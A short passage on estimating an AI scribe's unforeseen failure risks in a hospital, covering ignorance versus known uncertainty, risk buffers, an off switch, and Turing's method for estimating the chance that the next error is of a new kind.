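Failures that nobody has thought of are a harder problem. Kutej and Rass distinguish ordinary lack of knowledge from *ignorance*, in which people can't identify the possible outcomes or give even a wide range. The hospital's calculation covers only the path to harm that someone thought to include. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend leaving an ample buffer for unforeseen risks, but nobody can calculate how large it should be. Limiting the number of notes and being able to switch the scribe off would still reduce the harm from an unexpected failure.

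A firm can use a method devised by Alan Turing to estimate the chance that its next error will be of a new kind. Suppose auditors have logged 100 errors and sorted them by kind, and 12 kinds have appeared only once. The chance is then about 12 in 100. If that share stays high as the log grows, the firm has a good reason to delay wider use. The estimate depends on how finely the auditors divide the kinds, and it leaves out any error they can't recognise.
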